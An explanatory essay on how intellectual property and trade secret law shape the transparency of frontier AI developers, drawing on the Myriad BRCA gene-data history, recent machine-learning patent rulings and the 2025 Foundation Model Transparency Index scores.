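# How intellectual property and trade secret law shape the transparency of frontier AI systems

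## What the law protects in an AI system

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build them and sell access, mostly through chatbots and programming interfaces. They publish some facts about how they make and test a model and keep the rest secret. Intellectual property law, which gives people and firms control over inventions, writings and valuable information, supports much of that secrecy. Legislators, regulators, courts and outside researchers want to see some of the withheld information, for example to judge whether a model is dangerous or whether its developer copied other people's work. Whether they can see it, and on what terms, depends partly on which kind of legal protection covers it.

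### The parts of a frontier model

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. The training data are the text, code, images and other material the model learns from. Training methods are the choices developers make to turn data into a model: its architecture, how the data are mixed and filtered, how good answers are rewarded, and a great deal of engineering. Some of these methods are recorded in code and configuration files, and some are known only to staff.

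Chatbot users normally see the model's answers but not its system prompt, its evaluation results or the developer's safety procedures. A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Evaluation results record how the model did on tests of its abilities, its errors and its capacity for harm. Safety procedures are the company's internal rules on matters such as which tests must precede a release and who can stop one.

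### Patent, copyright, trade secret and contract

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in exchange for a public description of it. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025), a guide for practising lawyers, gives the US term as 20 years from filing, after which anyone may use the invention. The description usually becomes public long before then. Slides from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list publication after 18 months among the drawbacks of patenting, along with the chance that the application yields no protection. But a patent holder can stop even a competitor who had the same idea independently, according to the guide to trade secrets from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency.

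Many AI techniques do not qualify for patents. *A Practical Guide to Protecting AI Models with Trade Secrets* (Ghiam and Pauling, 2025) notes that US courts treat much software as an abstract idea, which cannot be patented, and that some models use off-the-shelf algorithms that are not new.

Copyright protects the expression of an idea, such as the text of a manual or the code of a program, but not the idea itself. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (TRIPS, 1994) sets minimum standards for all members. Article 9 excludes ideas, procedures, methods of operation and mathematical concepts from copyright (*TRIPS Agreement*, Japan Patent Office copy). Copyright therefore stops a rival from copying a developer's training code line by line, but not from writing new code that does the same job. Protection begins automatically once the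 author fixes the work in a tangible form. In the US, copyright in work that employees write for their employer lasts 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends sooner. The owner need not publish the work. According to Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret*, an article for businesses, a US owner must register before suing, and registration may make the work public.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The holder does not have to file or disclose anything, and protection lasts for as long as the information stays secret and valuable. This protection is much weaker than a patent's because the law forbids only misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing the secret by improper means or in breach of a duty of confidence. Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the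 Artificial Intelligence Era* describes trade secrets as easier to get than patents but more fragile. Secrecy also carries the risk, mentioned in the NIST slides, that a competitor will independently develop the same technology and patent it.

A contract can cover anything the parties choose, for as long as they agree, and the company reveals information only to the other party. Employees sign confidentiality clauses, outside testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and users accept terms of service. But a contract binds only the people who made it, so a stranger who finds a leaked file has broken no promise. The developer must instead rely on trade secret law, which can apply to outsiders who knew, or should have known, where the file came from.

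Applied to the parts of a model, these rules give roughly the following picture.

| Part | Patent | Copyright | Trade secret | Contract can bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not the numbers; perhaps a method of producing them | Doubtful | Yes, until the developer releases them | Staff, cloud hosts, licensees |
| Training data | No | Individual works, often other people's; perhaps the selection | Unpublished data; the choice and mixture of public data | Data sellers, annotators |
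| Training methods | Possible, if new and eligible | Code and manuals, not the method | Yes | Staff, contractors |
| System prompt | No | The wording, if original enough | Until it becomes widely known | Staff, users |
| Evaluation results | No | The wording of reports, not the findings | If rivals would gain from them | Outside testers |
| Safety procedures | Possible for a technical safeguard | The text, not the procedure | If secrecy gives a commercial advantage | Staff, outside testers |

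Several of these entries are inferences from general rules. For example, copyright in weights is doubtful because no person writes them. According to the article on Mondaq, the US Copyright Office takes the position that copyright cannot protect most works that AI generates, and similar reasoning would seem to apply to numbers that an automatic process sets. A developer could reply that its engineers shaped that process creatively. The exact terms of trade secret law matter because it provides the main protection for most of the items in the table.

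### The legal tests of a trade secret

Two statutes dominate in the US. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) lets a holder sue in federal court. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act (UTSA) is a model law from 1979 for the states, 48 of which have adopted it by the count in Kilic (2024), *Into Uncharted Waters*, a study for a Canadian think tank. The federal definition, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), starts from a list so broad that almost any financial, scientific or technical information falls within it. Two conditions then narrow it:

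- the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret;
- the information has independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means.

The UTSA's test is nearly the same as the federal one. Both depend on whether the information is generally known to people who could make money from it, who are mostly competitors. The federal text referred to "the public" instead until Congress changed it in 2016. The official comments to the UTSA give the example of a metal-casting method that is unknown to the general public but known throughout the foundry business, and so can't be a trade secret.

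The same comments allow several firms to hold the same trade secret if each discovered it independently. These two rules are in tension for frontier AI, where only a handful of companies compete at the top. Two laboratories that found the same training trick may each still have a trade secret, but if all of them found it, the trick is probably common knowledge in the trade and no longer legally a secret, even though nobody outside has heard of it. Outsiders cannot tell which situation holds, and quite possibly the laboratories cannot either.

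The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, sets three conditions for protection. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have ready access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. These conditions repeat Article 39 of TRIPS almost word for word. Dubey (2026) stresses that the Directive sets only a minimum, which member states may exceed, and that differences in national court procedure leave gaps in legal certainty across borders.

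Article 39 uses the term "undisclosed information" instead of "trade secret". Kilic reads this as deliberate. On that reading, US negotiators wanted the treaty to recognise a property right, but the drafters tied the subject to unfair competition, so that countries need only offer a remedy against dishonest commercial practices. US law goes further and treats trade secrets as property for some constitutional purposes.

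The value condition matters most for safety information. A company may want to hide a bad test result because it would alarm customers or a plaintiff would quote it. Such a result fits the US wording poorly, because its value must come from competitors or others being unable to exploit it, and embarrassment is a different kind of loss. The case is stronger if the result also shows rivals which approach failed. The European wording may be more generous. Under a recital to the European Union's Directive, information has commercial value if disclosing it would probably harm the holder's business or financial interests, and a company could try to argue that this includes reputational damage. The recital excludes trivial information and the skills employees gain in the normal course of their work.

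### Misappropriation and reasonable measures

Under the United States Code, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. Misappropriation includes acquiring a trade secret by such means, and using or disclosing one without consent when the person knows or has reason to know that it came from somebody who stole it or who owed a duty to keep it secret. WIPO's guide describes the most common case, in which an employee takes a secret to a competitor. The employee is liable, and so is the competitor if it knew or was grossly negligent in not knowing. If the employee lied convincingly, the competitor is usually not liable for having received the secret, though in some countries it must stop using it once it learns the truth.

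Improper means can include otherwise lawful acts. The comments to the UTSA cite a case in which someone flew over a half-built DuPont chemical plant to work out its layout. DuPont had not roofed over the site, but courts do not expect a company to go to extreme expense to prevent such espionage.

Trade secret law protects information only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. According to the official comments to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, courts have accepted measures such as telling employees that a secret exists, limiting access to those who need it and controlling entry to the plant. WIPO's guide adds firewalls, passwords and non-disclosure agreements, and says that the standard varies with the size of the company, the value of the information, the risk of theft and the cost of preventing it. A street-food start-up that depends on one soup recipe may have to guard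 it more carefully than a large firm guards next month's advertising campaign. By that logic, a developer should need stronger security for its weights than for a system prompt. The rule also gives companies a legal reason for secrecy as well as a commercial one, because a firm that talks freely about its methods weakens any later claim that it was protecting them.

### Independent discovery and reverse engineering

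A competitor may lawfully work out a trade secret independently, and may normally buy a product and take it apart to learn how it was made. The United States Code expressly excludes both from its definition of "improper means", and the European Union's Directive lists both as lawful ways to acquire a secret. The Directive's stated reason is that trade secret law should not create an exclusive right in know-how. Such a right could give a company the main benefit of a patent without an expiry date or any requirement to disclose the invention.

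Courts apply the same idea to remedies. The UTSA's comments describe a dispute between two ski manufacturers in which the court held that an injunction should last no longer than the defendant would have needed to discover the secret lawfully. The misappropriator loses its head start and can then compete. Courts also consider how easily others could learn the secret from the product. In another case cited in the comments, the court refused relief because a company had sold and leased a camera without restriction, and anyone could have reverse engineered it in several days.

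Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) cautions that reverse engineering a product on open sale, though not improper under trade secret law, may still breach terms that the user accepted by clicking. The Directive allows such terms and lets national law limit them. A rival that sends a public chatbot thousands of questions and studies the answers is, on one view, testing a product on the market, though neither statute mentions this situation. If the terms of service forbid such querying, the developer has a contract claim. In Europe, the developer can also argue that the rival was under a valid duty not to acquire the secret this way, which would remove the Directive's protection for testing.

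Sprankling also suggests that AI may change what competitors can "readily ascertain". Courts have judged this by what a person could find with modest time and expense. In one case, a fireworks seller kept protection for a customer list because compiling it had taken hundreds of hours of cold calls. An AI system might compile a similar list quickly, and might also piece together a technical method from hints scattered across published papers. If courts judge by what AI can find, much of the information that is now protected would lose trade secret protection, and that could include some of AI companies' own training methods.

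### An example: a secret filtering rule

A developer might remove documents about dangerous biology from its training data so that its model knows less about making pathogens. The mere fact that it filtered the data is unlikely to qualify as a trade secret, because other developers already know that filtering is common and would save no work by learning that one more company does it.

A developer's specific rule for filtering training data can qualify as a trade secret. For example, a developer might score each document with a small classifier and discard everything above a certain score, except documents from a list of medical journals. Its engineers might have settled on this rule after forty versions that either let too much through or made the model worse at ordinary medicine. A rival that had the rule could skip those experiments. Classifiers, thresholds and exemption lists are all familiar,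 but according to WIPO's guide, a secret combination of public elements can qualify. The forty failed versions may qualify too, since the UTSA's comments extend protection to "negative" information, such as costly research showing that a process will not work. If the developer limits this information to a small team under confidentiality agreements, it probably has a trade secret. An engineer who took the information to a competitor would be misappropriating it, but a competitor whose own staff arrived at the same threshold would not.

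Some facts fall in between and are harder to place: what share of the data the filter removed, how often it made mistakes, and whether the finished model could still answer questions about pathogens. A regulator would learn a lot from these results about whether the filter works. A rival would also learn something, but far less than from the rule. A company that answers every question about the filter with "our filtering is a trade secret" treats the general fact, the results and the rule as one thing, though its claim is sound for only part of what it covers.

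### Why companies can claim too much

A patent examiner reads an application and can reject it, but no office registers or checks trade secrets. As a result, according to WIPO's guide, a trade secret carries no presumption of validity, and the holder must prove in court that the information meets the conditions. Until then, its status as a trade secret rests on the company's own assertion.

Graves (2025), in *What Is Ready Ascertainability?*, argues from a collection of most of the available US cases that courts often fail to apply the rule denying protection to information that competitors could easily assemble from public sources, especially in disputes about complex technology. Plaintiffs have a reason to claim broadly and vaguely, because nobody has to register a secret or even write it down before suing. Graves quotes a California court's remark that, when owners draw their own boundaries,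 "human nature prompts us to ask for more, not less". He also describes what he calls gerrymandered claims, in which a plaintiff lists the features that two products share, omits those that differ, and calls the overlap a secret. California, home to several of the largest AI developers, left this "readily ascertainable" condition out of its version of the UTSA, although it remains in the federal statute.

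Graves is a litigator, and the cases he discusses are mainly disputes between companies and their former employees. The journalists and researchers who request transparency have less power to test a claim, because they usually cannot sue to find out whether a trade secret label is correct. Kilic writes that information companies label proprietary often fails the legal conditions for a trade secret. It is hard to know how often, because courts rule only on labels that someone challenges. Companies have a clear incentive to overclaim, since doing so carries little immediate risk and they may otherwise give away something they cannot get back. Some overclaiming may be honest, because a developer knows little about what its rivals have already found out.

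### Public and confidential disclosure

The validity of a trade secret does not determine who may see it, but a company that publishes secret information permanently loses trade secret protection for it. Sprankling cites a California decision that an internet posting may not end that protection if it is so obscure or short-lived that the people who could profit from the information never learn of it. A developer that publishes a technical report cannot count on this exception. However, it loses protection only for what the report reveals. Announcing that it filtered its data, for example, does not give up the filtering rule.

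A trade secret stays protected when a company discloses it to a regulator, court or evaluator who must keep it confidential. Companies also share secrets with staff, suppliers and business partners under confidentiality agreements, and the UTSA's comments treat such controlled sharing as consistent with secrecy. US law also gives immunity to whistleblowers who report suspected crimes to officials in confidence.

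The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive does not affect laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets to the public or to public authorities, and it treats disclosure required by law as lawful. Authorities keep their duties of confidentiality over what they receive. In trade secret litigation, lawyers, experts and court staff who see a secret that the court has identified as confidential must keep it secret even after the case ends.

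In an American dispute described in WIPO's guide, a court took the middle course. Detroit Medical Center managed its medical supplies with an inventory system from GEAC Computer Systems, under a contract that kept the system confidential. When the hospital hired an outside contractor to run its information technology, GEAC stopped maintaining the system. The court ordered GEAC to give the contractor confidential access. It held that the public interest in adequate medical care outweighed the general interest in confidentiality agreements, especially as GEAC had been willing to grant access on conditions.

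Trade secrecy is therefore a serious objection to publishing something, but a much weaker objection to showing it in confidence to someone with a good reason to see it. Confidential disclosure still carries risk, because each new recipient could leak the secret. A company may fairly ask whether a regulator can protect model weights as well as the company does, or whether an evaluator also works for a rival. Conditions on access can at least partly address these concerns about the recipient's security and loyalty.

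## How limits on patents encouraged secrecy in biotechnology and software

A patent gives an inventor 20 years of exclusivity in exchange for publishing a description detailed enough for others in the field to make and use the invention. Those people can study the description as soon as it is published, but they must wait for the patent to expire before using the invention freely.

An inventor who cannot get a patent loses one reason to publish. Many lawyers therefore predict that inventors will keep more secret when courts narrow patent eligibility, the rules on which kinds of things can be patented at all. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), writing that trade secret law "will encourage invention in areas where patent law does not reach" (quoted in Sprankling).

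The prediction that limits on patents encourage secrecy should hold only if the inventor can profit from the invention while hiding it. A company can hide a process that runs in its own factory or on its own servers, but anyone can buy a new corkscrew and see how it works. The prediction also assumes that a patent would have revealed the information the company now hides, which was not true in the best-known case from genetics.

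### The Supreme Court widens and then narrows eligibility

*Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980) made many biotechnology patents possible. Ananda Chakrabarty, a scientist at General Electric, had altered a bacterium so that it could break down several components of crude oil, which might have helped clean up spills. The Patent Office refused a patent on the bacterium itself because it was alive. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this did not matter, because the law allowed patents on things people make and Chakrabarty had made something markedly different from anything in nature.

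For the next three decades the exceptions to patent eligibility, which covered abstract ideas, laws of nature and natural phenomena, stayed narrow. Patent applicants seldom ran into them, according to *Sorry you asked?* (Cook-Deegan, Geary and colleagues, 2024), a study of patents and genetic testing. Companies routinely patented genes they had isolated in the laboratory. Between 2010 and 2014 the Court greatly widened the exceptions.

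*Mayo v. Prometheus* (2012) concerned a method for adjusting the dose of certain anti-inflammatory drugs. A doctor gave the drug, measured the levels of the substances the patient's body made from it, and compared them with thresholds for too little and too much. Prometheus Laboratories held the patent rights and sued when the Mayo Clinic planned its own test. The Court held that the relation between those levels and the drug's effect is a law of nature, and that adding steps doctors already took did not make it patentable.

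In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), the Court held that DNA with a natural sequence is a product of nature and so cannot be patented, even after a laboratory has isolated it. The Court left complementary DNA, a laboratory-made copy that omits the parts of a gene that do not code for protein, eligible for patents. Most genetic tests do not involve making such copies, so the exception did little to protect companies that sold tests.

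*Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) applied the approach of *Mayo* to software. Alice owned patents on using a computer as an intermediary in financial trades, so that neither side risked paying while the other defaulted. Under the Court's two-step test, a judge first asks whether a patent claim, which defines what the owner controls, is essentially about something ineligible, such as an abstract idea. If it is, the judge asks whether the claim adds enough to make a real application of the idea. Alice's claims failed because settling trades through an intermediary was an old practice, and using an ordinary computer to do it added nothing inventive.

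*Show Me Your Secrets* (Vogt 2022) describes how software firms first relied on trade secrets and contracts, then on copyright, then on patents, and returned to trade secrets as the limits of patent protection became clear. This order fits the prediction that limits on patents encourage secrecy. But over the same years, much software also moved from disks that customers owned to servers that sellers controlled, which made secrecy easier regardless of what the courts decided. Vogt concedes that secrecy limits the evidence to broad surveys and lawsuits that reach a final ruling.

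### Myriad's patents and its private database

Harmful mutations in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Scientists identified BRCA1 in 1994 and BRCA2 in 1995, and some of them worked with Myriad Genetics, a company in Salt Lake City. Public or non-profit money paid for much of the work, as Cook-Deegan, Conley and colleagues (2012) note in *The next controversy in genetic testing*. Myriad patented its discoveries and acquired BRCA patent rights from others. By 1998 it had driven commercial rivals out of the US market with warning letters and two lawsuits, both settled. One of its patents covered any method of detecting an inherited variant in BRCA1, for any purpose, including research.

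Most BRCA tests give a clear answer, but in a significant minority the laboratory finds a variant and cannot tell whether it is harmful. Geneticists call this a variant of unknown significance, and it leaves the patient without guidance on decisions such as whether to have preventive surgery. To classify the variant, researchers need many cases to see whether relatives who carry it also tend to develop cancer. Almost every US sample went to Myriad, so it saw more variants than anyone else. It also offered free tests to the relatives of patients with unclear results, which helped those families and enlarged the company's database.

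Myriad at first deposited the variants it found in the Breast Cancer Information Core, a public database maintained by the US National Human Genome Research Institute, but it made its last major deposit in November 2004. Company officials told Cook-Deegan that they had stopped because of trouble matching data formats, and that after 2005 they deliberately kept the data as a trade secret. Clinicians who used Myriad's online system had to agree not to share data without permission. Myriad still published some articles. For the most extensive one, investigators with access to its database studied 1,433 variants whose effects were unclear and classified 118 of them, 18 as harmful and 100 as neutral. The article gave the sequences of those 118 but not of the more than 1,200 others.

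Several Myriad scientists and executives also gave a scientific reason, according to *Choosing a BRCA Genetic Testing Laboratory*, an article addressed to clinicians and insurers. They argued that public databases were so poorly curated that contributing to them would do more harm than good. *Comparison of locus-specific databases for BRCA1 and BRCA2 variants* supports their concern about quality. It checked variants from patients whom Myriad tested in late 2013 against five public databases and found conflicting classifications both between databases and within them. But that evidence dates from nine years after the decision, and public data will be worse if the laboratory with the most cases stops contributing.

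The effect on patients is hard to measure exactly. Myriad claimed in 2012 that 3% of its tests gave an unclear result, compared with 20% at most European laboratories. The company took those figures from a market research report, so they deserve some caution. Cook-Deegan and colleagues nevertheless judged the same year that Myriad's private database was probably the main reason for the gap. A laboratory in Malta, where Myriad's patents were not in force, could lawfully test a patient but could not look up Myriad's data on her variant. No one outside the company could fully check its classifications.

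Myriad stopped sharing data in 2004, five years before its opponents sued and nine years before the Supreme Court struck down its gene claims, so losing those claims cannot explain its secrecy. At the time, its patents were in force and the law on patent eligibility was still generous. The company might have feared a future challenge, but a more ordinary explanation is that databases and trade secrets do not expire as patents do, a point Cook-Deegan makes in *Our Shared Code*.

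Myriad's patents helped it build secret knowledge of what individual gene variants meant, because they sent nearly all US patients to the company for testing. The patents described the genes, but Myriad learned most of what the variants meant later, from testing patients. A patent holder has no duty to publish what it discovers after filing.

### Rebuilding the data in public

Two rival firms announced BRCA tests within hours of the 2013 ruling, and others followed. Myriad sued some of them over patent claims that it said the Court had not addressed, but those cases had ended by February 2015 without stopping any of the rivals. The newcomers had far less data than Myriad and good reason to pool what they had. BRCA Exchange, a free database that an international alliance set up at the University of California, Santa Cruz, listed 11,923 variants at its first release in October 2016, fewer than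 Myriad held. By March 2024 it listed 72,467.

Some of the pooled data was less open. The testing companies Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp contributed to BRCA Share, which was free for academics but charged commercial users a subscription. *BRCA Challenge* compared BRCA Share with BRCA Exchange. It found 13,341 variants that had a reference classification in BRCA Exchange but had not been assessed in BRCA Share, and 2,228 for which the reverse was true. Where a variant had been classified in both, the classifications mostly matched.

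Insurers had some power over laboratories because they paid for the tests. In 2012 Cook-Deegan and colleagues suggested that insurers refuse to pay unless a laboratory shared its data, either with the insurer alone or with the public. The insurer Aetna later said it would favour companies that deposited data in ClinVar, a US government database of variants in all human genes, as Check Hayden reported in *Myriad Genetics embroiled in breast-cancer data fight*.

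Myriad took much longer than its competitors to share its variant data. On a call with investors in May 2014, it was still pointing out that its competitors relied on public data. It was not due to start sending variants from its hereditary cancer test to ClinVar until 2023, according to 360Dx's *Myriad Genetics to Submit Hereditary Cancer Risk Variants to ClinVar in 2023*. By April 2024, ClinVar's page *Myriad Genetics, Inc* showed 119 submissions for BRCA1 and 185 for BRCA2, compared with 1,189 for MSH6, a gene whose mutations raise the risk of bowel cancer.

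Myriad's conduct after 2013 fits the prediction better than its conduct before. Once the patents were gone, Myriad had more reason to guard its database, which was one of its main remaining advantages. The field became more open, however, because many laboratories could now test the genes and publish what they found. The ruling was only one cause of this. The government would have launched ClinVar anyway, and the cost of sequencing a human genome had fallen from about $12 million in 2006 to about $1,200 in 2015. One laboratory's medical director told Cook-Deegan and colleagues, for their 2024 study, that the laboratory would have gone ahead with testing many genes at once whatever the Court decided.

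### What studies of patents and investment found

The most careful of the studies that Cook-Deegan and colleagues reviewed in 2024 is by the legal scholars Arti Rai and Colleen Chien and their co-author Clark. They compared patent applications in molecular diagnostics with a control group of other applications, before and after *Mayo* narrowed eligibility. They attributed to the ruling only the change beyond that in the control group, a method called difference-in-differences. After *Mayo*, diagnostics applicants waited longer, failed more often and ended up with longer main claims, which usually means narrower ones. Overall patenting in diagnostics did not fall, but small firms became less inclined to seek patents.

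Sasha Hoyt applied the same kind of comparison to venture capital and estimated that investment in diagnostic technology over the four years after *Mayo* was nearly $9.3 billion lower than it would have been without the ruling. Paul Michel, a former chief judge of the federal patent appeals court, cited a draft of Hoyt's paper when he blamed the Supreme Court for a shortage of Covid tests. David Taylor surveyed 475 investors and concluded that patent eligibility was an important reason for hesitating to invest in biotechnology, medical devices and drugs, though not always the most important.

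The investment figure is less reliable than it looks, because a control group removes only the effects of shocks that hit both groups, and diagnostics had several of its own. In January 2013 insurers stopped paying for genetic tests by the number of DNA segments and moved to a fee schedule that gave laboratories less control over prices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) repeatedly raised and withdrew the prospect of direct regulation. From 2015 the fraud at Theranos, a blood-testing company once worth $9 billion, made investors warier of the whole industry. These events probably explain some of the missing $9.3 billion. The number of genetic tests on the US market also grew from 74,000 in 2018 to 175,000 a few years later, although a count of tests is a crude measure of invention.

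These studies measured patents, money and products, which are only indirect evidence of secrecy. A company files fewer patents if it switches to secrecy, but also if it stops inventing. Patenting in diagnostics did not fall overall, which is evidence against a mass switch to secrecy there. It did fall among small firms, some of which may have switched to secrecy or left the field.

### Machine learning patents since 2025

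*Recentive v. Fox* (2025) was the first ruling by the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, on whether machine learning patents of this kind are eligible. Recentive Analytics had sued Fox over four patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts. According to Sheppard Mullin's *Not A Categorical Ban*, one of the patents allowed any suitable machine learning technique. The trial court applied the two-step *Alice* test. It found that the patents claimed an abstract idea and, as Greenberg Traurig's *Federal Circuit Machine Learning Patents Ineligible in Recentive Analytics* explains, that they added only generic techniques and conventional computers.

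In April 2025, the Federal Circuit ruled that a patent is invalid if it applies generic machine learning in a particular setting without claiming a specific way to improve the machine learning itself, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025). IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive's Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that December. The ruling is a greater threat to companies that apply existing models to new tasks than to frontier developers, who spend heavily on improving the methods.

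*Ex parte Desjardins* (2025) gives an example of such an improvement. Google had applied for a patent on a way to train one model on a series of tasks. Models tend to lose earlier skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The claimed method adjusts the model's parameters to do well on the new task while protecting its performance on the old one. An appeal board at the US Patent and Trademark Office rejected the claims as ineligible. The Office's new director, John Squires, then took up the case on his own initiative, and his review panel called the rejection "troubling", according to Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025).

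The panel accepted that the claims contained mathematics but found that, taken as a whole, they improved how the model operates, so it vacated the eligibility rejection. As Barnes & Thornburg's *New Eyes on AI* notes, the panel left in place a separate rejection for obviousness, so Google still did not have its patent. Eligibility is only the first requirement, and many AI methods that meet it will turn out to be small steps from published work.

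In December 2025 the Office added *Desjardins* to its manual for examiners. Kim's memorandum announcing the addition, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (2025), presents it as consistent with existing practice, but applicants still noticed a difference. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026), by February 2026 the Office was treating AI inventions more favourably than it had in years. The manual guides examiners but does not bind courts, so a developer could obtain a patent under the more favourable guidance and a court could then invalidate it under *Recentive*.

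Congress could settle patent eligibility by statute. The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act of 2023 would have replaced the exceptions that judges created with a short list. It would have made a process eligible if nobody could practically perform it without a machine, such as a computer. That would have covered almost any method of training a large model. Congress did not pass the bill, and its sponsors introduced a new version in 2025. Cook-Deegan and colleagues warned in 2024 that such a law might only move litigation to the rules on obviousness and disclosure, which courts could use to reach the same results.

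### How much an AI patent must reveal

US patent law requires a patent's description to show that the inventor had the invention and to enable a skilled person to make and use it. The broader the claim, the more the description must enable. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down claims to every antibody that blocked a certain protein involved in cholesterol, because Amgen had not enabled people to make the whole class. Eligibility for a patent can also depend on disclosure. Under a passage of the examiners' manual that Kim reproduces, a bare statement that an invention improves a technology does not count unless the description has enough detail for a specialist to see the improvement.

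Under these rules, patents still reveal little about a commercial model. A patent on a method to prevent catastrophic forgetting must explain how to protect the old skills during training, but it need not include the resulting weights, the company's training data, or the results of its safety tests. It is enough that a skilled reader can use the method, even if they train on other data and get different weights. The law also requires inventors to describe the best way they know of carrying out the invention, but since 2011 failure to do so has not been grounds for invalidating a patent.

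A developer could therefore patent part of a technique and keep the valuable details secret. For example, a patent on a rule for filtering dangerous biology out of training data would have to explain how to build a working filter of that type. But the developer could probably give a range of thresholds without disclosing the exact one it uses or the versions that failed.

Disclosure rules are stricter for biotechnology inventions that words cannot adequately describe. An applicant who claims a microorganism may have to deposit a living sample, which others can obtain once the patent issues. A similar rule for model weights would make AI patents far more revealing. Companies could avoid it by claiming only training methods, and they would have a strong reason to do so, because anyone who obtained the weights could run the model.

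### Would broader eligibility make frontier AI more transparent?

The best argument that more reliable patent protection would increase disclosure is that trade secrets offer little protection against independent discovery. A handful of laboratories work on similar problems and hire from one another. A developer that expects its rivals to find a new training method within a year gains little from hiding it, but a patent would let it stop them from using the method. If courts reliably upheld such patents, more companies might file, and their descriptions of the methods would become public. Engineers could then discuss the patented methods at conferences, and regulators could ask about them without requesting trade secrets. Small firms might respond most, because they often need patents to attract investors and were the ones that pulled back from patenting diagnostics after *Mayo*.

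The opposing argument is that patents suit frontier training badly even when they are available. Rivals train their models inside their own data centres, so a developer could rarely tell whether they had copied its patented method. Publishing the method in a patent would then help competitors more than the patent could restrain them. Twenty years of exclusivity is also worth less when a method may be obsolete within two years. Such a company would keep its best methods secret whatever the rules on patent eligibility, and might patent mainly what rivals could already see in its products.

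Patents can also get in the way of outside scrutiny. Before 2013, fear of being sued kept most US laboratories other than Myriad from openly offering BRCA tests, so patients struggled to get a second opinion. A federal advisory committee had proposed exempting patient care and research from liability for infringing such patents, partly so that others could verify a result. Three of its members dissented, and industry groups campaigned against the idea. A broad patent on a method of testing or monitoring AI models could deter independent evaluators in the same way.

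Laboratories could rebuild Myriad's data because any laboratory can test people for the variants. Outsiders cannot rebuild a company's model weights by pooling what they know, or discover what was in its training data by collecting their own, so the comparison with genetics is too hopeful in this respect. Myriad's data is more like a developer's records of how people use its model. Running a popular chatbot gives the developer a view of failures and misuse that nobody else has, much as the BRCA monopoly gave Myriad a view of rare variants, but the developer does not need a patent to get it.

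On this evidence, broader patent eligibility would probably lead firms, mainly smaller ones, to disclose more about their techniques but very little more about the weights, data and test results of particular models. In genetics, comparable data became public only when competitors had a reason to pool it and insurers began to reward laboratories that shared it.

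## What AI companies withhold and why

AI developers publish far more about what their models can do than about how they made them. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and several other universities have measured this difference with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models, which include frontier models, are large models that can serve as the base for many products.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

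*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition of the index, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question about whether the company has disclosed certain information. Thirty-four cover the data, computing power and labour that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself and how the company tests and releases it, and 36 cover what happens once people use it. A company earns a point for each sufficient disclosure, even if the facts are unflattering.

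Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion and then invited the companies to respond, and this step raised scores by almost 10 points on average. A company can sometimes earn a point without revealing the information, for example by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure.

The average score was just under 41. IBM led with 95, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two smaller firms that sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14. The scores are for the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. Newer models have since replaced them.

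Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and how people use their models:

| Subject | Average share of points | Examples of what the indicators cover |
|---|---|---|
| Data properties | 15% | Size of the training data, languages, subject areas |
| Usage data | 25% | Amount of use, purposes, countries |
| Computing power | 26% | Hardware, amount of computation, energy, water |
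| Impact | 29% | Number of users, largest business and government customers |
| Data acquisition | 31% | Main public, licensed and human-made sources |
| Risks | 32% | Results of tests for harm, names of outside evaluators |
| Release | 69% | Terms of use, record of changes |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | Forbidden uses, enforcement |
| Downstream mitigations | 75% | Safeguards for products built on the model |

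No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test the model, although such overlap can inflate test results. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost to build.

The average in 2024 was 58, but the two averages are not really comparable. Only nine indicators stayed the same in 2025, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter and scored a different set of companies. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, still presents the fall as a sign that companies grew less transparent. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's official summary, reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before.

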